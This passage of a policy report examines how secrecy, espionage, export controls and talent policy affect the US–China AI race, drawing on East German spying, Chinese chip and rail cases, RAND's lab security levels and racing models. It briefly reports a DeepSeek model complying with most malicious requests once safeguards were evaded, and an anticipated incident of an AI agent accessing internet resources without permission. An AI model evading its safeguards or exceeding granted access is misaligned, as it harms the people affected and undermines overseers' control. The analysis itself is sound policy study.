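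Refusing the contracts would have protected the sellers' know-how only if all four had refused. According to Chinese accounts of the 2004 tender, Siemens lost the first round because it asked too much for its technology, then returned a year later with a lower price.

#### How the technology spread

Lin and colleagues used patents to measure the effect of the technology transfers. They compared cities with and without subsidiaries of the train makers, types of technology that were transferred with types that weren't, and the years before and after 2004. These comparisons should remove the effect of anything that raised patenting across a whole city, type of technology or country.

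| Measure | Extra growth in patents |
|---|---|
| All patents in the transferred technologies | 42% |
| Patents for minor technical changes | 38% |
| Patents for inventions | 27% |
| All patents, without the train makers and their certified suppliers | 20% |

About half of the effect therefore came from companies and institutions that had not received the technology directly. Patenting increased more in fields close to the transferred technology and in cities with strong university research in related subjects, even if those cities had no train factory. Lin and colleagues think the universities passed on what they learned while helping the train makers. Distance between cities made no measurable difference in this version, but *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021) reports significant spillovers to nearby firms.

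The results are based on the number of patents, which is a poor guide to their value. Chinese governments were also subsidising patent applications in these years, although a subsidy would distort the comparison only if it favoured railway technology in those cities. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank critical of Chinese industrial policy, argues that China's success led to fewer inventions in other countries. ITIF (2021) estimates that non-Chinese companies would have received twice as many American rail patents if CRRC, the merged Chinese train maker, had held 15% of the world market rather than 70%.

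### What East Germany gained from spying

Nobody can measure what theft contributed to China's rise, because the records are secret. East Germany's records of its own spying became available after 1989. Its foreign intelligence service's database listed 189,725 items of scientific and technical material from 2,968 informants in the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate the value of the spying.

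They used keywords to match 151,627 of the items to 16 industries. For each industry, they tested whether more information over three years led to a smaller productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output that the quantity of labour and machinery doesn't explain. They allowed for each country's own patenting, the size of the existing gap, and lasting differences between industries.

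East Germany may have sent spies into the industries where it expected to fall behind, which would make spying look less useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the information they would have expected from informants already in place in 1970. In a separate test, they used the loss of information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate. The stolen information did not consistently predict productivity in 18 other Western countries, which never received it.

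They conclude that East German productivity, relative to West German, would have been 13.3% lower in 1989 without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as an increase of about 15% over what it would otherwise have been, and puts the return at roughly €10 billion a year. The productivity gain equals about nine years of East German growth at the 2017 working paper's average rate of about 1.5% a year. But West German productivity was nearly three times as high, so two decades of spying left most of the gap in place.

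Three more detailed results come from that working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), whose overall estimate was smaller:

- Most of the benefit came from a small number of items that the service rated "very valuable", 2.8% of those it assessed.
- The effect was about 12 times as large in the industries closest to West German productivity as in those furthest behind. Engineers who were nearly level could presumably make better use of what they received.
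- Spying reduced East Germany's own patenting.

Electronics was the main target, accounting for about two-thirds of the classified items. West German productivity in the sector was 376% higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the gap would have reached 562% without the spying, so espionage slowed East Germany's decline in electronics without reversing it. In 1986 the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the service for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered them in 1988, but East Germany never managed large-scale production. In a *Science* article reposted by OODA Loop, Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the service, says espionage "hit a wall" when the country turned to advanced computing, and Meyersson calls it "a way to keep up" rather than a way to become a world leader.

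*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes a 2018 report that relied heavily on Glitz and Meyersson's study to estimate that cyber theft cost the European Union up to €60 billion. The study doesn't support that use, because Glitz and Meyersson found no effect on West German productivity. They also could not have detected sales that victims lost to thieves, because the two Germanies hardly competed for customers.

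### How far the comparison carries over to AI

| Case | How the know-how arrived | Progress | Would tighter secrecy have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips (SMIC) | Hired engineers, theft | About four years behind after two decades | No, but it would probably have delayed the start |
| Memory chips (CXMT) | Purchased files, hired engineers, alleged theft | About three years behind after nine years | Possibly slowed it |
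| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Hired engineers | A prototype | It has not yet happened, mainly for other reasons |
| Telecoms equipment | Joint ventures, hiring, some copying, public research | World leader after 25 years | No |
| High-speed rail | Purchase | Level after six to 13 years | Only if every seller had refused |

A rival can use a leaked AI method much sooner than leaked know-how from these industries. SMIC had TSMC's process documents and still needed years to run the process profitably, while an AI lab that learns a method may need only a few months to train a model with it. But AI labs can also rediscover methods much faster, because they can test an idea without building a factory. The chip industry's long lags therefore can't be used to estimate how long an AI secret would last.

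Chip-making also depends on suppliers that governments can cut off. Washington stopped Jinhua by blocking its access to equipment, five years before a court decided whether the company had stolen trade secrets. Training methods have no equivalent supplier, and an engineer who leaves a lab can take them along. AI labs still need chips, however, and the same bottlenecks in lithography and memory limit how many AI chips Huawei can make.

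The East German results give some support to those who want tighter security. Chinese labs are only months behind, and East German industries gained most from stolen information when they were nearly level with their rivals. If a few stolen items produce most of the benefit, a lab could also protect much of its lead by guarding a few methods closely, as Aschenbrenner proposed. But East Germany faced a trade embargo and had few other sources of Western technology. Chinese labs can read published papers, download open models and train on the outputs of American ones, so spying would probably help them less than it helped East Germany.

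The fall in East Germany's own patenting is harder to apply to China. Huawei increased its research as it grew, and the railway programme raised patenting. Both had to sell products in competition or adapt designs they did not fully understand, while East German companies could ask an intelligence service for the technology they wanted. However, Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance has described a danger similar to East Germany's in distillation, which can hide a lab's own mistakes.

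Theft is also easier to detect in hardware. According to Tech Monitor, TSMC bought a device with an SMIC chip on the open market, examined it and said it had found features strikingly similar to its own. An American lab can similarly inspect a Chinese open-weight model, because the weights reveal much of the architecture. They reveal far less about how the developer chose its data or rewarded answers during reinforcement learning, so the theft of those methods could go unnoticed even when the weights are public.

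## Choosing between lab security, export controls and talent policy

Washington crippled Jinhua by cutting off its supply of equipment, while TSMC's lawsuits only delayed rivals in gaining its engineers' experience. The United States has similar tools for AI. Labs can guard their methods, the government can restrict chip exports, and visa rules can influence where researchers work.

| Tool | What it delays | How surely | Main cost | How long the effect lasts |
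|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security | The spread of unpublished methods through theft and loose talk | Fairly surely against criminals, doubtfully against a determined state | Slower research | Months for each secret |
| Export controls | The growth of China's compute | Partly, because of smuggling and changes of policy | Lost chip sales, and perhaps a stronger Chinese chip industry | Years, until Chinese chipmakers catch up |
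| Attracting and keeping foreign researchers | Discovery in China | Slowly, and nobody has measured it | Somewhat more insider risk | A researcher's career |

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2026 framework is the most detailed guide to protecting methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it from an earlier RAND scheme for protecting model weights, using published cases and the judgements of 20 experts. It matches each level of security to a class of attacker.

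| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Two-step login, email security | Any lab |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, secure channels, exit procedures for departing staff | Any lab |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Formal compartments, no personal devices or USB drives, monitoring of staff behaviour | A lab willing to work like a defence contractor |
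| 4 | A state agency using 100 people, a year and $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, travel rules | Probably only with government help |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Vetted staff, no remote work, perhaps living quarters on site | Probably only with government help, after years of preparation |

The framework lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain a lab's insights. The weights report covered 38 of them, such as software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery and compromised suppliers. Most of the six new ones exist because people can say, overhear or see an idea. A spy might draw out an employee in conversation, approach someone who has left, or read a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, and thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured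 systems and former employees.

Because a lab's methods are spread across so many places, the framework's central principle is compartmentalization, or letting each person see only what the job requires. At level 2 this is an informal habit. Level 3 adds named compartments with lists of authorised staff. At level 4, encryption and the operating system separate the compartments, so a planted spy could reach only one subject. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

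This last rule would slow research, because AI researchers often need to combine findings from different subjects. Level 4 also requires staff to report relationships, take holidays (so that colleagues can spot irregularities) and submit to checks as they leave. It bans AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own machines. Level 5 allows no exceptions to its rules, even when a system breaks down.

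Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the slowdown as a percentage. Their experts agreed that the top levels would be expensive but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the framework is a better guide to what protection requires than to how many discoveries would be lost to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe even level 5 as only plausibly able to stop most top-priority operations.

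The top security levels need special buildings, vetting systems and suppliers, which can take years to arrange. Since a typical secret gives a lead of months, a lab that starts now would mostly protect methods it has not yet discovered.

### When a slower lab keeps a larger lead

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow the labs and calls the problem a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown on its own loses ground to its American competitors, so none wants to go first, even though the country would gain if they all did. He adds that tightening security gradually now would slow the labs less than a crash programme later, which fits the long preparation times in the RAND framework.

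His argument that an edge growing at 90% speed beats no edge assumes that every method leaks and that Chinese labs discover nothing themselves. In general, security widens the lead when

q × L > s

Here *L* is the share of American progress that reaches China only through leaks, *q* is the share of those leaks that the new measures stop, and *s* is the slowdown. With a 10% slowdown, *L* must be above 10% if the measures stop every leak and above 20% if they stop half.

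The table shows how much the American lead in methods would grow each year, measured in months of progress by American labs at full speed. The last two columns assume a 10% slowdown.

| Chinese pace without leaks, as a share of the American pace | Share gained only through leaks | No new security | All leaks stopped | Half of leaks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 10.8 months | 4.8 months |
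| 50% | 50% | 0 | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 1.2 months | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 95% | 5% | 0 | −0.6 months | −0.9 months |

In the second row, Chinese labs make six months of progress a year unaided and steal another six. If security stops all the theft, American labs make 10.8 months of progress, Chinese labs make six, and the American lead grows by 4.8 months.

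Chinese labs' measured lag behind American ones has been roughly steady, which fits the rows where the lead does not grow without new security. The answer then depends on how fast Chinese labs would progress without leaks. That pace is probably well over half of the American one, because they would still learn from published papers, American products and distillation. If it is 80%, security that stopped every leak but slowed American labs by 10% would add only about a month a year to the American lead.

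Measures at levels 1 and 2 easily pass this test because they impose almost no burden. If measures at levels 4 and 5 slowed American research by 30%, then even if they stopped every leak, they would be worthwhile only if Chinese labs could manage less than 70% of the original American pace on their own.

The calculation changes if Chinese labs rediscover each method a fixed time after American labs discover it. Stopping leaks then delays Chinese labs by a fixed amount, about five months in the earlier example. A 10% slowdown at American labs loses 1.2 months of progress a year, which would cancel that gain in about four years. The gain would last longer if Chinese labs rely on American products for hints, because slower American labs would slow them too.

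### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, so China matches that year's best models only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese labs are a few months behind, and their cheap models win customers around the world while the Chinese military uses those models for cyberattacks.

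Anthropic credits Chinese labs with world-class talent but says a shortage of compute holds them back. In its view, they stay close through two channels. One is American chips, which they smuggle in or rent in overseas data centres. The other is American models, which they distil and also use as research assistants. Anthropic asks the government to:

- stop smuggling, restrict the use of overseas data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment;
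- make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and help labs share information about them;
- promote exports of American AI.

The paper does not include stolen methods among its channels, although Amodei had warned a year earlier about spies and secrets worth $100 million. It may leave them out because it addresses policymakers, while much of lab security is the labs' own responsibility.

The hoped-for 24-month lead is larger than the compute gap alone would produce. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter export controls would leave the United States with 11 times as much compute as China. By the formula used for earlier lags, that would put China just under 11 months behind, and a 24-month lead would require 225 times as much compute. Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and find more methods. But better methods give a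 lab an advantage only while its rivals lack them, so the longer lead also depends on lab security.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from all three requests. Chip controls weaken competitors that sell similar models for less, limits on distillation make Anthropic's models harder to copy, and export promotion brings it customers. Chipmakers and Chinese labs would bear most of the burden, whereas strict lab security would slow Anthropic itself.

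In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions Anthropic's motives. He doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is the right one to complain about distillation. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai likewise finds that the proposals in a separate essay by Amodei overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests, though Fudan, as a Chinese state university, has its own stake. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims but doesn't justify rejecting them. Epoch AI, which sells no models, shares Anthropic's view that compute matters most.

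### How far chip controls can be relied on

Chip controls depend on consistent government policy. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not replace it until November 2026. For those 18 months, data centres in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies. Washington also approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though Beijing held many back.

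The November rule on overseas data centres meets part of Anthropic's request. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported the rule while President Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping. A later deal could loosen it.

The rule's direct effect may be modest. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article from a German stock-market site, cites Institute for Progress estimates that China will have 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which is lower than other counts, and will add 1.3 million in 2027, about half of them through remote access. If the rule halves that remote access, China loses about 325,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of its expected total. Under the lag formula, this amounts to only half a month. Companies that train their best models abroad would lose more. The article also cites a report that several Chinese labs are stretching their release cycles from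 six months to a year or longer.

One of the three main arguments against broad chip controls is that they have not worked. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls tightened. He would limit controls to military threats and weapons of mass destruction, though he concedes that they have legitimate security uses and have slowed Huawei and SMIC in the short term. But Epoch AI, CAISI and UK AISI find a larger gap than he does, and nobody knows how small it would be if China had been free to buy any chip.

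Critics also say that controls push China to build its own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his allies argue that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026). Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. But China's main chip fund dates from 2014, eight years before the controls, and Beijing has blocked American chips even when Washington allowed their sale. The controls have probably sped up an effort that China would have made anyway. A memory shortage still limits Huawei's chip production.

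Another objection is that export controls target the wrong activity. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) points out that they restrict the training of frontier models but not the use of AI in factories. Chinese manufacturers can run cheap open models on modest hardware and collect industrial data that American labs lack. This argument is strong if the contest is about the wider economy, but it matters less if the aim is to delay China's most capable models.

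The disagreement depends heavily on how soon AI will change the balance of power. Ding argues in ChinAI that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to transform armies and economies. If AI takes that long, delaying China by a year or two would matter little, while a Chinese chip industry beyond the reach of future controls would be a lasting loss. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, which would make the delay valuable and leave China little time to build its own chip supply. A reader of Ding's essay objected that he gives too little weight to the chance of very rapid progress.

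### Keeping researchers in America

Guarding secrets protects what American labs already know, but a student article in The Stanford Review argues that policy should focus on the people who will make the next discoveries. It notes that American student visas require Chinese doctoral students to arrive intending to return home. It also cites the $2.7 billion that Google paid to bring back Noam Shazeer, the researcher behind several advances in language models, although Google already owned most of his research.

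A researcher who stays in California helps an American lab and is unavailable to a Chinese one. That researcher can also keep making discoveries for decades, while a stolen method soon goes out of date.

The article is an opinion piece and does not estimate how many more graduates would stay under different rules. Most top Chinese researchers at American institutions already stay, which limits what a new visa policy could add. Such a policy also would not reach the many DeepSeek researchers who have never studied or worked abroad. Still, the downside of easier visas is small, and existing evidence suggests that harsher treatment drives people away.

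### Conflicts and mutual support

Strict security conflicts with openness to foreign talent when labs screen by nationality, since a broad exclusion would remove many of the best researchers. Level 5 could have the same effect without a nationality rule, because it requires a government clearance or an equivalent check, and American clearances normally go only to citizens. Rules on foreign travel and relationships would also burden people with family in China the most. Compartmentalizing information avoids much of this conflict because it limits what each person knows rather than who may work at the lab.

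Chip controls and lab security support each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen method is worth little to a lab without the compute to use it. Anthropic makes the same point about distillation, which also takes compute. Yet a shortage of chips makes most stolen methods more valuable, so tighter controls give China more reason to steal and American labs more reason to invest in security.

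Talent policy can also make secrets last longer, because a Chinese lab with fewer experienced researchers would take longer to rediscover a method.

The best use of extra effort depends on why Chinese labs have stayed close:

| Main explanation | Lab security | Export controls | Attracting researchers | Which gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked methods | Large gain if it stops most leaks | Limit what China can do with stolen methods | Little gain, and slightly more insider risk | Lab security |
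| Independent discovery | A few months, mostly by protecting unreleased work | Slow the experiments that test new ideas | Keeps some future inventors out of Chinese labs | Export controls at first, talent policy over decades |
| Compute, including smuggled and rented chips | Little gain | Large gain if enforcement is consistent | Little gain | Export controls |
| Distillation | Little gain, unless labs also restrict accounts and hide reasoning | Some gain, since distillation needs compute | Almost none | Export controls, though limits on customer access would do more |

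## How secrecy affects the race

Measures that lengthen the American lead could also change how carefully both countries build their models. Some strategists want a long lead because it would leave time for caution. Others fear that secrecy makes each side assume the worst about the other and hurry.

### The lead as a safety margin

Situational Awareness gives the best-known version of the first view. Aschenbrenner expects the greatest danger around the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because labs may not yet know how to control it. A country with a long lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months or moving much of its compute from building stronger models to making them safe. He thinks a lead of two months, unlike one of two years, would leave no margin for safety. If it became clear that the United States would win, he would offer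 China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on dangerous technology.

Anthropic makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, labs feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments become reluctant to regulate them. It also argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead.

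China's measured lag is much shorter than the lead either of them wants. If China is seven months behind, a six-month pause uses up nearly all of the lead. If secrecy added five months, as in the earlier example, the same pause would leave a six-month lead. Secrecy might therefore allow one pause of the length Aschenbrenner has in mind, but it would not produce a two-year lead without a large advantage in compute.

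### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

A longer lead makes the race safer only if the leader uses the time for safety, and the history of the atomic bomb gives reason to doubt that it would. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but he and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, citing the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even when Germany was clearly losing. By the time of the test, the war with Japan still put pressure on the project, but the United States was no longer racing Germany.

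War games provide similar evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. In these games, companies usually stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. This is weak evidence about real companies because it rests on three organisers' recollections and the players had nothing at stake.

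American politicians have also used the race as a reason to do less about safety. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress did not enact. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that leads disappear within months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gets little in return. Secrecy would weaken this objection if it made leads last longer, but the politicians who wanted fewer rules already believed that the United States was ahead.

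A leading developer can also use its head start for defence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could find and fix security flaws. By Anthropic's own account, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

A lead over China also does not slow the race between American labs. A lab that paused or tightened security on its own would lose ground to its American competitors. Supporters of a single national project hope it would remove that competitive pressure.

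### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team gains a lot by skipping precautions.
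- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The stronger team knows this and cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

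Suppose that µ is 2, enmity is 1, an American lab has a capability of 1.4 and a Chinese lab has 1.0. If both labs know these figures, the American lab chooses a safety level of 0.4. This gives it a score of 1.0, which the Chinese lab cannot beat even with no precautions. The American lab wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If each lab knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that capability. The American lab chooses 0.7 and wins with a 30% chance of disaster.

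Knowledge helps when the gap is wide. If the Chinese capability is only 0.4, an American lab that knows this can take every precaution and still win. If it doesn't know, it again chooses 0.7 and accepts a 30% risk. The overall effect of information depends on how often the two labs are close, which the model's formulas average over all possible capabilities. For two teams they give these chances of disaster:

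| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When enmity between the teams is high, more information never lowers the danger and usually raises it. In the last row, where enmity is lower, it is safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

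These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas Anthropic argues that the US–China contest has no finish line. The model also leaves no room for luck, because the most capable team always wins once every team has chosen its safety level.

### When knowing a rival's position makes the race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model the team with the higher score is only more likely to win, and the probability depends on a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

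P(team 1 wins) = e^(*m* × *k*₁) / (e^(*m* × *k*₁) + e^(*m* × *k*₂))

Here *k* is capability minus safety, as before, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. With a lead of 0.4, a team wins about 60% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 10. When decisiveness (*m*) is low, cutting corners does little to raise a team's chance of winning, so teams have less reason to do it.

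This changes the result about information. In one set of calculations with high enmity, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above 6. Below that, it was safer, because a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks. Complete ignorance was never more dangerous than private knowledge, but AI labs know their own abilities.

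Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when progress depends on a search for new ideas and high when a technology extends an existing one. On that reasoning, openness about capabilities is safer while labs still need breakthroughs as large as reasoning models, and riskier if labs can make predictable progress by adding compute.

### How a stolen method differs from a known position

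Both models concern what each side knows about the other's capability. Stealing a method changes the capability itself, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage to future work. The rules of the simpler model, from Armstrong and colleagues, can show the effect of theft. In this table, enmity is 1 and the American lab's capability is 1.4. A stolen method raises the Chinese lab's capability from 0.4 to 1.0.

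| Situation | American safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, and both know the gap | 1.0 | American lab | 0% |
| Theft that the American lab knows about | 0.4 | American lab | 60% |
| Theft that the American lab has not noticed | 1.0 | Chinese lab | Just over 40% |

In the last row, the American lab takes every precaution because it thinks it is far ahead. The Chinese lab needs only a slightly higher score to win, which it can reach with a safety level just under 0.6. The leader takes fewer precautions if it discovers a theft, but it can lose the race if the theft stays hidden.

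Theft can also bring in more competitors. Aschenbrenner warns that if American secrets are poorly protected, several rogue states could also be close behind. In the model, with µ at 2, enmity at 1 and every team's capability known to all, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

A lab can keep its methods secret and still reveal how capable its models are. American companies already partly do this by publishing test scores for the models they release but not their training recipes. Keeping methods secret preserves the gap between the two countries, and the other side can see from published test results how wide it is. The case for lab security therefore doesn't depend on hiding capabilities.

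A smaller gap can also reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a leak that helps it catch up adds danger. If the two sides are very hostile and the laggard is fairly strong, the laggard uses the risky technology while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

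The second case could describe China, which is only months behind. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs may be cutting corners because they are behind, but they may also care less about misuse, in which case catching up would not make them more careful.

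A leader can also trade its secrets, but only those the laggard has not already stolen. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that such pacts can sometimes be self-enforcing.

### False alarms

Secrecy about who is ahead can make a country race against a threat that doesn't exist. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, the Americans had learned that they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this "missile gap" to show how a state that wrongly thinks it is behind takes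 more risks.

The episode supports only part of that argument, because a programme started by a false alarm can continue after the error is discovered. The United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, and most of that build-up came after it had discovered its mistake.

Openness has also caused alarm. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and the United States hurried its own into orbit four months later. By contrast, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

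False alarms about AI are most likely to concern models that outsiders cannot test, such as unreleased ones or those in a state programme. Rivals can test a released model. But disclosure does not always prevent panic, as when investors misread DeepSeek's published training cost in January 2025.

### Checking agreements about hidden work

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would have to check that the other was complying. Aschenbrenner thinks such a deal would be unstable. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a cheater would have gained little by building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI brought decisive power, a country could gain that power through a secret crash programme. His conclusion depends on a short lead being decisive, and people who expect a gradual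 change in the balance of power reject that assumption.

In the war games, deception was common even after players signed agreements to slow progress, and the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most frequent events. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. If real governments behaved like that, a long lead would bring a risk of military attack.

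Training methods are nearly impossible to inspect, so most verification proposals focus on chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that large data centres report how they use their chips and accept audits and, later, inspections. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether a chip is in use, so labs could accept the check without exposing their methods.

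Algorithmic secrets are the weak point of a system that monitors training compute. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements would undermine it. Regulators have often used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold above which a training run needs extra scrutiny. A lab with secret methods five times as efficient as the published ones could stay under that threshold at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and still train a model that would need 4.5 × 10²⁶ with published methods. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss the model. Secrecy also makes an agreement harder to reach because it gets in the way of trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

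### The US–China AI dialogue

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed that, as a first step, their governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and set up a separate channel for serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab48, 2026, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*).

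The announcement left out most of the practical details. It did not specify which agencies would run the channel, which incidents would trigger its use, when it would start, or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

In November, Bessent said that the new dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He described the incident channel as still being set up, and the report does not confirm that the promised round of talks had taken place. At the start of December, the dialogue had a list of topics but no published rules.

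Neither the summit announcement nor Bessent's update mentions stolen methods or distillation. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

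Secrecy could still hamper the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He expects one likely reason for using it to be an AI agent that gains access to websites or other internet resources without permission. A warning about such an incident might reveal what an unreleased model can do, though not necessarily how the lab trained it. A government that fears revealing where it stands in the race could delay the warning or leave out details the other side needs.

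Washington has dealt with theft and distillation separately, through prosecutions, sanctions and the Commerce Department's talks with Chinese regulators in Chengdu.

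## Arguments for government control of frontier labs

Prosecutions and sanctions punish theft after it has happened. Some strategists want the US government to prevent it by supervising the labs closely or taking them over. Their argument from secrecy runs as follows:

1. The labs' unpublished methods will decide which country leads in AI.
2. Only a state can keep such methods from another state's spies.
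3. The US government must therefore run the labs or supervise them closely.

### How well the argument holds

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes one of the most detailed cases for a national project, but it calls Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage". If this is right, secrecy can slow China down but cannot take it out of the race, which weakens the first premise. The premise would hold if an American lab found a method that rivals could neither rediscover nor replace with more chips.

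The evidence for the second premise mostly concerns model weights. Situational Awareness cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of an AGI model if it made this its top priority, even after a crash security programme by private companies. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less take a government project. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about algorithmic secrets, which he thinks companies could probably protect on their own from ordinary economic espionage. But both he and RAND's experts doubt that companies alone could withstand an all-out effort by a state.

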